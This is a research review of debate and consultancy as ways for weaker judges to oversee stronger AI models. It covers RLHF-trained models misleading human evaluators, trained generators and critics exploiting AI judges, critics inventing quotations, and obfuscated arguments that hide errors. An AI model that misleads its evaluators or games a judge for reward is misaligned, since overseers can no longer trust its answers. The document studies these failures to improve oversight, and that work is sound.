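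These results support claim (b) if skill means accuracy, since a judge who checks a more accurate critic should become more accurate too. They are weaker evidence about persuasiveness, because nobody made the critics more convincing without changing their accuracy. The more capable pairs also had more capable judges. For instance, the large Qwen3.5 model argued before a judge with 35 billion parameters, but when that 35-billion-parameter model debated, its judge had only 4 billion. Separating the debaters' effect on accuracy from the judges' would require putting both debaters before the same judge.

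## What happens when models are trained to win the judge's approval?

Prompting and best-of-N can only bring out or select behaviour that a model already has. Claims (b) and (c) are about what advocates do as they get better at winning, so training them to win is a more direct test.

Training changes a model gradually, so it can reach behaviour that the original model would almost never have produced. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Research Update: RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*. To illustrate it with numbers invented for this report, suppose a model uses an effective style of argument once in 1,000 attempts. A batch of 16 attempts will contain it less than 2% of the time. But if each round of training multiplies the odds of using it by 1.5, the model will use it about half the time after 17 rounds and more than 99% of the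 time after 30.

Training also adds a second outcome to measure, the accuracy of the trained model's own answers. Irving and colleagues proposed training models through debate, with the judge's verdict as the reward. Developers could then use the trained model's answers without holding a debate, so the accuracy of those answers is what ultimately matters. Claims (b) and (c) concern the judge's accuracy, which can change in a different direction from the model's. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high score by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task well.

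### A lone model trained on approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with no opponent and then had people check their answers. On QuALITY, the model chose one of two answers and argued for it. Its reward came either from a task-specific model that predicted human verdicts on such arguments or from a general one built on Chatbot Arena votes. In a second task, a model wrote programs for problems from the APPS dataset, which supplies an average of 34 tests per problem. The reward depended only on the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

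The researchers then recruited 35 evaluators for the reading task and 10 for the programming task. They did not know whether the model had produced an answer before or after training. Unlike judges in the hidden-story experiments, the readers could see the passage, but they had only three minutes. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the code.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
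|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but evaluators approved of their answers more often and made more mistakes. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance.

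The changes in approval and error rates can be used to calculate how much of the extra approval went to wrong answers. If the share of right answers stays the same, approving one more right answer lowers the error rate by as much as approving one more wrong answer raises it, so the rise in approved wrong answers is half the sum of the two changes. For programming, this is about 14 points, which means nearly all the extra approval went to wrong programs. With the general reward on QuALITY, wrong answers account for 8.4 points of the 9.4-point rise in approval. With the task-specific reward, approved wrong answers rose by 10.8 points and approved right answers fell by 4.8. This is the pattern that claim (c) predicts.

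Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding them for correct answers. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem.

*Is the Evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' Valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found that the rewards were more flawed than the original paper had disclosed. The code cut the QuALITY stories so short that for about 86–88% of the questions, the model being trained had too little of the text to find the answer. The reward models received none of the story. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward was a poor measure of whether it did.

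Chandna and colleagues repeated the version with the general reward, using a newer model that reasoned before answering and giving the story to both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they restored the cuts but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance and did not fall. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain on the other two rewards. The code also shortened about a third of the programming problems, so the programming result may be inflated too, though probably by less.

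*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a longer version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They deliberately withheld the story from the task-specific reward model because people with limited time cannot check long texts either, and they note that the judges in QuALITY debates do not see the story. This is a reasonable defence of withholding the story from the reward model, but it does not justify showing the consultant only the beginning. A consultant is supposed to know the story, and it cannot hide a decisive passage that it has not read. The QuALITY result therefore shows what a model may learn when it cannot find the truth and the reward model cannot detect it, but it is weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF has this effect.

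### Debaters and consultants trained in the same way

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained both kinds of advocate from the same small model, Llama 3 8B. The advocates argued for assigned answers to questions about QuALITY stories hidden from the judge. The model first learned to imitate transcripts of debates by people and GPT-4, then practised against copies of itself. At each turn, it wrote two speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. A speech's reward was the judge's final confidence in the speaker's answer, averaged over the debates that continued from that speech.

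The training method was a version of direct preference optimisation, which usually tells a model only which of two outputs is better. Arnesen and colleagues also used how much better it was. If two speeches earn rewards *r*₁ and *r*₂, the debater's target probability for preferring the first is

1/(1 + e^(−7(*r*₁ − *r*₂))).

If one speech leaves the judge 70% confident and another leaves it 50% confident, the training target is an 80% probability of preferring the first. If the first speech leaves the judge only 51% confident, the target is 52%, so the model learns little from the comparison.

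The researchers trained a version of GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts to act as the judge. Without that training, it agreed with consultants 72% of the time, which would have rewarded them too easily.

Training raised the debaters' expected win rate against other versions from 31% to 67%, and judge accuracy rose by four points (p < 10⁻⁶). Consultants also became more persuasive, winning about 50% of their sessions, up from 36%, but judge accuracy did not change. The debate result supports claim (b), but the consultancy result does not support claim (c), which predicts a fall in accuracy.

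Judge accuracy in consultancy averaged 68% across the stages of training. Under the earlier formulas, this implies that training raised the consultant's success rate with right answers (*h*) from about 54% to 68% and its success rate with wrong answers (*w*) from about 18% to 32%, an increase of about 14 percentage points in each.

Khan and colleagues may have seen accuracy decline because their consultants were much more persuasive. Arnesen and colleagues point out that the judge in that experiment agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time, which limits accuracy to 60%. A consultant that wins half its sessions imposes no such limit, so further training could still have lowered accuracy.

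Debaters and consultants also learned to use quotations differently. By the end of training, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than at the start. Consultants quoted 70% fewer, though this change was barely significant. In their second speech, 98% of what consultants quoted repeated their first. The researchers then showed the transcripts to GPT-4o, which had not been used in training. Debaters that had won more often with the original judge also tended to win more often with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, so much of what they had learned seems to have worked mainly on the original judge.

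### A generator and a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the model chose its own answers to competition-style mathematics problems, so training could improve its choices, which is impossible when the experimenter assigns the answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class using verdicts from a smaller judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Training did not change the judge, which could solve about 67% of the test problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below that level but soon overtook the judge.

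The same model wrote a solution as the generator and a short critique of it as the critic. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The generator's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's was the remaining share, so six votes out of eight gave them 0.75 and 0.25. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. A third version rewarded the generator for matching the correct answer, which gave an approximate upper limit. In the other two versions, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure results.

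They measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

(*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*)/√((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

*TP* and *FP* are the numbers of right and wrong solutions the judge accepts, and *TN* and *FN* are the numbers of wrong and right solutions it rejects. The MCC is 1 if every verdict is correct and close to 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. It reveals failures that accuracy can hide. If 75 of 100 solutions are right, a judge that accepts all 75 and 24 of the 25 wrong ones is 76% accurate but has an MCC of only 0.17. A judge that accepts 57 right solutions and six wrong ones is also 76% accurate, but its MCC is 0.47.

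In the baseline, the generator's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell. The generator's accuracy peaked early and then declined. With a critic, the MCC held steady for much longer, and accuracy reached a higher peak and stayed near it. The peaks were 72.6% for the baseline, 74.7% for debate and 77.3% for training on the correct answers. Debate therefore recovered

(74.7 − 72.6)/(77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

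of the gap. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, found a similar contrast without training, on ten coding questions.

The 45% is rough because the upper limit comes from a single training run. The share would be 37% if that limit were one point higher and 57% if it were one point lower. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues calculated a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because they counted repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

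Debate's stability matters more than the two-point difference, because developers can find the baseline's peak only if they have the correct answers, in which case they would not need a judge. Without those answers, they could easily train past the peak.

Part of this stability might have come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the model, and only half of each batch trained the generator. A model that changes more slowly should take longer to start exploiting the judge. But when the researchers played earlier and later versions of the generator and critic against each other, neither role improved consistently after about 40% of the training. This suggests that the generator had mostly stopped changing, rather than still moving slowly toward exploiting the judge. A baseline run at the same slower pace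 would show whether slower training explains the stability.

### A weaker judge and an extra round

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues also weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words. The lone generator then learned to exploit the judge sooner. Adding a critique made the judge's MCC more stable, and letting the generator reply to the critique made it more stable still. With this extra round, the generator trained by the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as one trained by the standard judge with a critique alone. In preliminary experiments, the extra round did not help the standard judge, whose performance was already holding up without it.

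This result gives claim (a) some support, because an extra turn helped most where the judge was weakest on its own. However, the generator's reply was always the last turn, so the experiment did not test whether the possibility of another reply would have improved either side's arguments.

### The critic can exploit the judge too

The critic gains whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one. Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions, but training made them as adversarial as the others. In preliminary runs with no limit on critique length, the critic won almost every time and the generator's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, though they may also have stopped critics from explaining subtle errors. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them.

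A companion article, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, explains why a dishonest critic is acceptable. Only the generator's first solution will be used after training, so the debate can still serve its purpose if the critic lies, as long as the generator learns to give correct answers. This is a weaker requirement than the original hope that both debaters would argue honestly.

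In a separate experiment, the researchers kept the generator fixed and trained the critic using the correct answers. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. A critic may therefore recognise an error without being able to persuade the judge of it, either because the judge is hard to sway or because its verdicts are too noisy for the critic to learn from.

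Two simpler alternatives also failed. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions led to faster exploitation than asking it to judge a single solution. Using a critic that did not train alongside the generator gave results similar to or worse than the baseline. Seeing two competing answers was therefore not enough here, although in Arnesen and colleagues' QuALITY experiments, rebuttals seemed to add little once the judge had heard both sides.

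### Better answers from a worse judge

Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment on the harder questions from MATH, a set of competition problems. One copy of Qwen3-30B proposed a solution and another criticised it. The judge was either the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B or a copy of Qwen3-30B. In the longer version of the debate, the proposer could reply to the criticism, and the critic then responded last.

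The proposer's accuracy rose in every run. With the weaker judge, debate did better than a lone proposer but worse than training on the correct answers. But in the longer debates, this judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 of about 100 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The Qwen judge declined in the same way, but more slowly and less severely.

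These results count against claim (b), since the judge became less accurate as the debaters trained. But a judge that rejects too many solutions can still provide a useful reward if right solutions win more often than wrong ones, because the training method compares each solution's reward with the average for several attempts at the same question.

A less accurate judge can give a model more incentive to be right. In an invented example, three quarters of the model's solutions are right. A harsh judge accepts 20% of the right solutions and 5% of the wrong ones, so its verdicts are correct 39% of the time. A lenient judge accepts 95% of the right solutions and 90% of the wrong ones, so its verdicts are correct 74% of the time. Yet being right raises a solution's chance of acceptance by 15 points with the harsh judge and only five with the lenient one. Judge accuracy always rises and falls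 with this difference in acceptance rates when half the answers are right, as in assigned consultancy, but one can rise while the other falls when the model chooses its answers.

Wells and colleagues attribute the exploitation to the critic's one-sided reward and to the critic speaking last. Speaking last cannot be the whole explanation, because the critic also did so in the main DeepMind experiment, where the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Critiques there were limited to 150 words, whereas Wells and colleagues allowed 768 tokens per turn, several times as much. The tasks and models also differed. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues argue that Qwen had little left to learn from MATH, so holding back its reasoning was the only way to leave room for improvement.

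The results from Wells and colleagues are also more preliminary. The researchers used one random seed per set-up and put more work into the debate prompts than into those for the lone proposer. They call the findings signs of life and do not firmly claim that debate is the better method.

### Is a lone generator a consultant?

Wells and colleagues call their lone proposer "Consultancy", and it does resemble consultancy because it argues to the judge with no opponent. So does the DeepMind baseline, a simple form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge provides the reward.

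The closest match is open consultancy, because the generator chooses its own answer. It can increase its reward by solving more problems, which is probably why its accuracy rose before it fell. A consultant assigned a wrong answer can't do this. The generator also makes only one statement, and the judge asks it no questions.

Concealment also differs because a mathematics problem has no hidden passage to leave out. The generator can only hide a flaw in its own reasoning, and a sufficiently able judge could find that flaw or solve the problem independently. The baseline's decline therefore supports the broader concern about training a lone advocate on a weak judge's approval, but not the specific idea that the advocate misleads by selecting evidence.

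The trained consultants in the QuALITY experiment fit claim (c) more closely. They did not make the judge less accurate, but they won only half their sessions. A proper test of the claim would train assigned consultants on full stories until they win much more often, and would measure their success separately for right and wrong answers.

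## Do additional rounds help the judge?

Claim (a) is about the prospect of further rounds, but the simplest experiment is to hold more rounds and see whether the judge becomes more accurate. Khan and colleagues did this on 400 QuALITY questions, using AI judges and GPT-4-Turbo advocates that chose the best of 16 arguments. Their debates and consultancies ran for up to six rounds.

### Up to six rounds

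In debate, the judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy stayed high as the debates went on, but GPT-3.5-Turbo's fell significantly after the second round. In consultancy, accuracy rose with the number of rounds because consultants defending wrong answers became less persuasive.

Debate should have improved too if extra rounds mainly helped the honest side expose errors. Khan and colleagues infer that the dishonest debater became more persuasive over the rounds. They attribute this to the honest debater's poor choice of quotations, which also contributed to 67% of their human judges' mistakes in debates. The honest debater often failed to quote a decisive line from the story or repeated a quotation from an earlier round. A debater that repeats itself gains little from a longer debate, while its opponent gets another chance to explain the evidence away. Khan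 and colleagues also suggest that weaker judges cannot deliberate well over a long exchange.

Another of their measurements points the other way. GPT-4-Turbo also served as the preference model that scored candidate arguments, and it gave the dishonest side lower scores in later rounds and the honest side higher ones. Both findings could be true for GPT-4-Turbo as a judge if later rounds mostly made it more confident in verdicts that were already right. Raising its confidence in the right answer from 80% to 95%, for example, raises the honest side's score but leaves accuracy unchanged. This would not explain why GPT-3.5-Turbo got worse.

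Under the passage-selection model used earlier for lone advocates, both debate and consultancy should become more accurate with more rounds. Suppose there are 20 relevant passages and each advocate shows one favourable passage per round until it runs out. In debate, the judge picks the side that showed more passages and tosses a coin if they tie. In consultancy, the judge accepts the answer only if the consultant had a favourable passage for every round. Accuracy in both procedures is then 52% after three rounds, 71% after six and 97% after ten.

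The consultancy result fits this model, but the debate result does not. In the model, every round brings a new passage, all passages count equally, and the judge only has to count them. Real debaters may use their best evidence first, so later rounds add less. They also surround their quotations with commentary. In these experiments, commentary helped the wrong side more than the right one, so the extra commentary in a longer debate may mislead the judge.

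Even in consultancy, the improvement may have a cause other than consultants running out of evidence. In the model, many dishonest consultants run out within six rounds but honest ones almost never do, so only wrong answers should succeed less often. Khan and colleagues suggest instead that the judge became less inclined to agree with the consultant as it asked more questions, which should make right answers succeed less often too. They report in the text that both right and wrong answers became less persuasive, but mention only wrong answers in the caption to the same results. If the text is correct, running out of evidence cannot be the whole explanation.

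Other systems also gain little after the first few rounds. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) measured how well an AI judging system agreed with the labels in a safety benchmark, using κ, a score that corrects for chance agreement. The score was 0.57 without debate, 0.70 after one round, 0.73 after three and 0.72 after five. The paper attributes the final drop to noise and accumulating errors, though a change that small may not be meaningful. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) shows mathematically that gains diminish in discussions that end in a vote. Part of its explanation is that the participants' answers become more alike, which cannot happen when each debater must defend an assigned answer.

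Khan and colleagues did not vary the number of rounds for human judges. They used three rounds in their main experiments so that a debater could attack in the second and defend itself in the third. Of the 16 human judges they surveyed, 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful, and none said they usually decided after the first round.

### Questions from the judge

Extra rounds also give the judge more chances to ask questions. Human judges in Khan and colleagues' debates were equally accurate whether they could question the debaters or only read a finished transcript. On the larger set of 400 questions, AI judges became less accurate when GPT-4-Turbo questioned the debaters. Khan and colleagues found this surprising, since questions let a judge steer the debate towards whatever remains unclear.

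The judge's freedom to ask questions is one possible reason debate helped in the 2023 experiment at New York University but not in the 2022 ones. Khan and colleagues' result makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out, because their debates had a fixed length. A judge who got an evasive answer in the last round could not keep asking, whereas the 2023 judges could.

### Removing the rebuttals

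In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested what rebuttals add when the judge can see the whole problem. They used 976 competitive-programming problems, whose solutions had to pass hidden tests, and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows examples of a grid being transformed, and the solver must infer the rule and produce the exact output for a new grid.

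After the proposer's solution and the critic's opening statement, both gave two rounds of speeches, writing at the same time. In a shorter version, the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1. For correct solutions, F1 is

2*TP*/(2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*),

where, as in the MCC, *TP* and *FP* count the right and wrong solutions the judge accepts, and *FN* the right ones it rejects. Macro-F1 averages this with the equivalent figure for wrong solutions, so it too exposes a judge that accepts nearly everything.

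The table gives the gains in points of macro-F1. The last column is the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the judge also saw the rebuttals.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debate over open consultancy | Critic's opening over solution alone | Same verdict with rebuttals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | +18.5 | 96.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | +17.7 | 99.2% |
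| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | +14.0 | 94.1% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | −1.6 | 93.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | +2.3 | 86.6% |

In the three pairs where debate helped, almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and rebuttals made no measurable difference. The evidence is fairly precise for the largest Qwen pair, where rebuttals changed 36 of 976 verdicts and raised the error rate from 11.3% to 12.1%. Allowing for sampling error, they are unlikely to have lowered it by more than about half a percentage point. The Opus pair had only 119 puzzles, so rebuttals could still have lowered its error rate by up to five percentage points.

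Rebuttals did influence the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, making it more favourable to the proposer but no better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. They turned 104 of its rejections into acceptances and 28 of its acceptances into rejections. It accepted more wrong solutions but also rejected fewer correct ones, so its accuracy barely changed.

Earlier experiments by Elasky and Nakasako, from February 2026, were less favourable to debate. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, and judges did as well or better when they saw only the debaters' answers. When both participants were wrong, judges tended to accept whatever sounded plausible, and reading the transcripts made this worse.

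### When is the critic worth hearing?

The earlier explanation for the split between the pairs was that the critic must classify solutions better than the unaided judge, and the judge must check the critic's claims. Two of the transcripts show how much this checking matters.

One programming problem asked for a tree in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to a given total. The proposer's code treated a total of 3 as possible for a tree with three nodes, although the minimum is 5. Without a critic, the judge reran the sample inputs and accepted the code. With a critic, the judge worked out the minimum itself, tried an input that exposed the error, and rejected the code.

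In another debate, the critic's final speech pointed out that the code failed when the input was zero. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, replied that the code handled zero as a special case, which it did not, and accepted the solution with 99% confidence. The later round produced the decisive objection, but it made no difference because the judge never checked the code.

Replacing the judge in the largest Qwen pair further supports the first part of the explanation. When the 122-billion-parameter model judged the same transcripts, the score for open consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.81, while the score for debate stayed at about 0.84. Debate's advantage fell from 14.0 points to 3.3 because the larger judge could find most of the errors without help. Extra text alone seems less valuable than a good critic. Adding a second consultant, which argued for its own solution, did not significantly improve the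 larger judge's score and lowered the smaller judge's score by 5.6 points.

The evidence for the second part is weaker. Both parts held in all three pairs that benefited and neither held in the other two, so these five pairs cannot show whether either part would be enough alone. An AI model also labeled which verdicts involved real checking, and the researchers did not compare its labels with human ones.

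### Three effects of length

A longer debate can help the judge in three ways:

(1) The debaters can reveal more evidence.

(2) Each side has more chances to rebut the other.

(3) A debater who expects a possible reply may avoid claims that the opponent could refute.

Khan and colleagues changed both the amount of evidence and the number of rebuttals at once. To separate their effects, researchers could let debaters add quotations in later rounds without seeing what the opponent had written. In the experiment by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, the judge could already see the whole problem, so removing the speeches mainly took away rebuttals and any new tests the debaters proposed.

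Neither experiment provides much evidence about deterrence, the last effect in the list and the one that claim (a) depends on. Nobody had trained these debaters to win, so they had no experience of losing a debate because an opponent exposed a lie. A model might also adjust its arguments just because the prompt mentions another round, but judging a shortened version of a finished debate cannot reveal this, because the debaters wrote their opening statements before the debate was shortened.

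Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's debates were also cooperative. The researchers told the proposer and critic in the prompts that both could win if the solution was correct and the critic agreed. In an online discussion of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a commenter called this a "scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate, and the researchers agreed that it was not adversarial. A critic who gains by agreeing with a correct solution has much less reason to bluff.

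The training experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* comes closer to testing whether expecting a reply deters critics from bluffing, and its result is discouraging. When the judge was weak, critics learned to invent quotations and to accuse the generator of misreading the problem, and they behaved similarly whether they had the last word or always faced a reply. The generator responded with capital letters, bold type and accusations of its own. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it saw this reply, so the extra round may have helped through rebuttal without deterring the bluffs.

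In the earlier deterrence model, a guaranteed reply does not deter lying if the opponent seldom refutes the lie or the judge seldom penalizes it. This deliberately weakened judge may have penalized bluffs too rarely to discourage them, and a more capable judge might have produced a different result.

### How could an experiment isolate deterrence?

Researchers could train two groups of debaters from the same model. The first group would always debate for three rounds and know this in advance. In the second group, each debate would continue after every round with a probability of two thirds, so debates would also average three rounds. These debaters would know the rule but not when their debate would end.

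A random draw, rather than the judge, should determine when these debates end. If the judge decided when to stop, the debates that ended after three rounds would tend to be those in which the judge had just become convinced, which would bias the comparison between shorter and longer debates.

After training, a new judge would read three-round transcripts from both groups, matched for total length, without knowing which group had written them. Both groups would have the same number of chances to rebut, so a difference in the judge's accuracy would reflect what the debaters had learned to say under each rule. They might have learned to choose better evidence as well as to lie less, so the researchers should also check their claims against the source.

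With the numbers used earlier, the deterrence model implies that lying is no longer worthwhile once the chance of another round exceeds about 42%. It therefore predicts that debaters who always face a two-thirds chance of another round will avoid refutable lies throughout, while those who know that the third round is the last will avoid them in the first two rounds and use them in the third. If both groups lie equally often in the third round, the threat of a reply is not deterring them.

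The experiment would have to be large. If judges were 80% accurate on one group's transcripts and 84% accurate on the other's, the researchers would need about 1,400 transcripts from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also need several training runs per group, because two runs under the same rule can produce different debaters.

A cheaper version could use selection instead of training. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* describes a procedure that chooses arguments while taking the opponent's best response into account. Researchers could adapt it by scoring each candidate speech as

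(1 − *d*)*W*₀ + *dW*₁,

where *d* is the probability of another round, *W*₀ is the chance of winning if the debate stops immediately, and *W*₁ is the chance of winning after the opponent's best reply. They would select speeches at several values of *d* and show them to the judge without any replies. The judge would then read the same number of speeches in every condition, and only the threat of a reply would have influenced which ones the debaters used. If accuracy rose with *d*, that would be direct evidence for claim (a). If it did not, training might still produce the effect, because selection can only choose among arguments that the model already writes.

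## Can a dishonest debater hide an error in a long argument?

More rounds help the judge find an error only if the honest debater knows where to look. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe their group's debates between people on physics questions, in which a dishonest debater could often break a wrong answer into a long series of plausible steps. In these obfuscated arguments, both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong, so some step had to be false, but neither could tell which.

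The group had already blocked simpler tricks. Each side had to list definite claims, and the debate continued on one disputed claim at a time, to stop dishonest debaters from changing the subject. To stop them from changing what an earlier statement meant, a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that statement answered questions about it. Obfuscated arguments still worked, and as far as the researchers could tell, a dishonest debater could construct one for every physics question they were studying, including problems about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string.

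A dishonest debater can hide an error without planting it or knowing where it is. To defend a false statement, *F*, the debater picks another statement, *A*, that has an even chance of being true, and claims both "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". If *A* is true, the conditional is false, because *F* is false. If *A* is false, the claim "*A*" is false. Exactly one claim is therefore false, but nobody can say which without settling *A*. To split either claim, *X*, again, the debater picks a new uncertain statement, *B*, and claims "if *B*, then *X*" and "if that conditional is true, then *X*". If *X* is true, both new claims are true. If *X* is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on *B*. Ten rounds of splitting therefore produce 1,024 claims, exactly one of them false.

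### An example with prime factors

For example, one can show that a large number is composite (not prime) without finding a factor. If an odd number *n* is prime, 2^(*n* − 1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *n*. Since 2^90 leaves a remainder of 64 when divided by 91, 91 must be composite, but the calculation does not reveal its factors, 7 and 13. Computers can run better tests of this kind quickly on numbers with hundreds of digits. Nobody knows a fast way to factor such numbers, and the security of RSA encryption depends on this.

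Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048, a 617-digit composite number, has no prime factors other than itself. She chooses a number *X* and claims that there is no such factor below *X* and none above it. Bob has run a primality test, so he knows that at least one of these claims is false. But if he could reliably tell which, he could factor the number.

Further rounds do not help Bob. If he challenges a range, Alice splits it in two and makes the same claim about each half. If he is guessing between equally likely halves, then after ten splits the chance that the disputed range still contains a particular factor is one in 1,024. It takes about a thousand splits to reach a single number that the judge can test by division. By then, Alice's claim about that number is almost certainly true, so she wins.

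In the earlier example of counting primes, Bob always picked a half with a false count. He can do so under the PSPACE theorem because it assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power, which real debaters lack.

Barnes and Christiano do not expect this example to make a real debate fail. Bob could explain that checking his short proof is much easier than factoring, so Alice's failure to find an error in it is stronger evidence than his failure to find one in her argument. They worry more about their physics examples because the honest and dishonest arguments in them look alike.

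### Why not reject every long argument?

A judge learns very little from spot checks. Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps, and the judge thinks it equally likely that all of them are true or that exactly one is false. The judge checks 100 steps at random and finds no mistake. A flawed argument would pass that test 90% of the time, so the judge's confidence in the argument should rise only from 50% to 53%. To have a 95% chance of finding the false step, the judge would have to check 95% of the steps.

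A judge who rejected every long argument would reject many honest ones. The honest arguments that the group wrote out for comparison were also long, with about 30 claims in each before it was half complete. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of an individual claim to favour the honest side on it, which Barnes and Christiano consider probably unreasonable. Even a judge who is 99% sure of each of 100 independent steps should be only 37% sure that they are all true. If "there must be a mistake somewhere" were enough to defeat a long argument, a dishonest debater could use the same reply against every long honest one.

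An honest expert may need a long argument because the real reason for their belief is hard to explain. A physicist who has solved many problems may see at once that one approach will work and another will get messy. To persuade a layperson, the physicist has to replace that intuition with many small steps and may be no better than anyone else at finding an error among them.

The evidence that these arguments fool experts is limited. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaw, one of the researchers replied that the group had not tested this systematically. Barnes and Christiano were also less sure that the tactic matters in free-form debate, where a dishonest debater has easier options, such as being ambiguous or steering attention away from weak points.

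They conclude that a judge can trust an argument if it is small enough to search thoroughly, or robust enough that its conclusion could be false only if the argument contained many errors. Later protocols build on one of these two conditions.

### Writing out every step

One reader suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments in advance, so that each can point to an unsupported passage in the other's. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras made a similar idea precise in a 2024 conference paper on doubly-efficient debate. Holland and colleagues set out a version of this kind of debate for human judgements that may vary between occasions.

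Alice claims that a written procedure, which calls for human judgement at some steps, would produce the answer "yes" at least two thirds of the time. At each step, Alice states the probability that the next bit of the procedure's record is 1, given the earlier bits it depends on. She and Bob then generate a random number together, so that neither controls it, and use it with her probability to set the bit. Bob makes his own estimate and can stop the debate if hers is too far off. If he does, the judge samples human judgements for that step alone. Alice loses if her probability is off by more than a fixed tolerance; otherwise Bob loses. If Bob never stops the debate, the final bit is the verdict.

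If Alice's claim is true, she can win at least two thirds of the time by answering honestly, whatever Bob does. This result applies to procedures where small errors in individual judgements have a limited effect on the final answer. The protocol prevents obfuscation because Bob can check each step as it appears and never has to search for an error inside a claim Alice has not yet unpacked. Alice would have to write out more divisions than any computer could perform to defend her claim about RSA-2048 this way, while Bob's proof that the number is composite is short.

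The drawback is that an honest Alice must also write out everything. If each claim rests on ten others and this continues for six levels, the full argument contains a million basic claims. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare this to asking a programmer for documentation that answers every plausible criticism of the code in advance.

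### Asking Bob for probabilities

Prover-estimator debate, which the same group first circulated in 2025, lets Alice split a claim without writing out the whole argument. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Bob does not have to find the false subclaim, only to say how likely each one is to be true. The debate runs as follows:

Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. A random draw then picks yes with Bob's probability and no otherwise, and Alice earns a small reward if the draw matches her answer.

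(2) Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into *q* subclaims.

(3) Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.

(4) A random draw marks each subclaim true or false according to its probability, and an agreed rule combines the results into a value for the original claim. Alice gains if this value differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other.

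(5) Alice chooses one subclaim, and they repeat the process from step 2. At the lowest level, a human judgement replaces the random draw.

If *p* is Bob's probability for the claim and *z* is 1 when the value is true and 0 when it is false, Alice's reward with *k* levels left is

*r*^*k* × *s*(*z* − *p*),

where *s* is 1 if she said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". Bob's reward is the negative of hers. The factor *r* is less than 1, so the stakes rise as the debate approaches human judgement.

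Suppose Alice tries to hide an error by making a false claim that depends on ten subclaims. One subclaim is false, but nobody knows which. Bob gives the main claim a probability of zero and says that exactly one subclaim is false, with each equally likely to be the false one, so each has a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low. If the judge immediately decides whether it is true, Alice gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, so she gains nothing on average and Bob avoids losing without finding the error.

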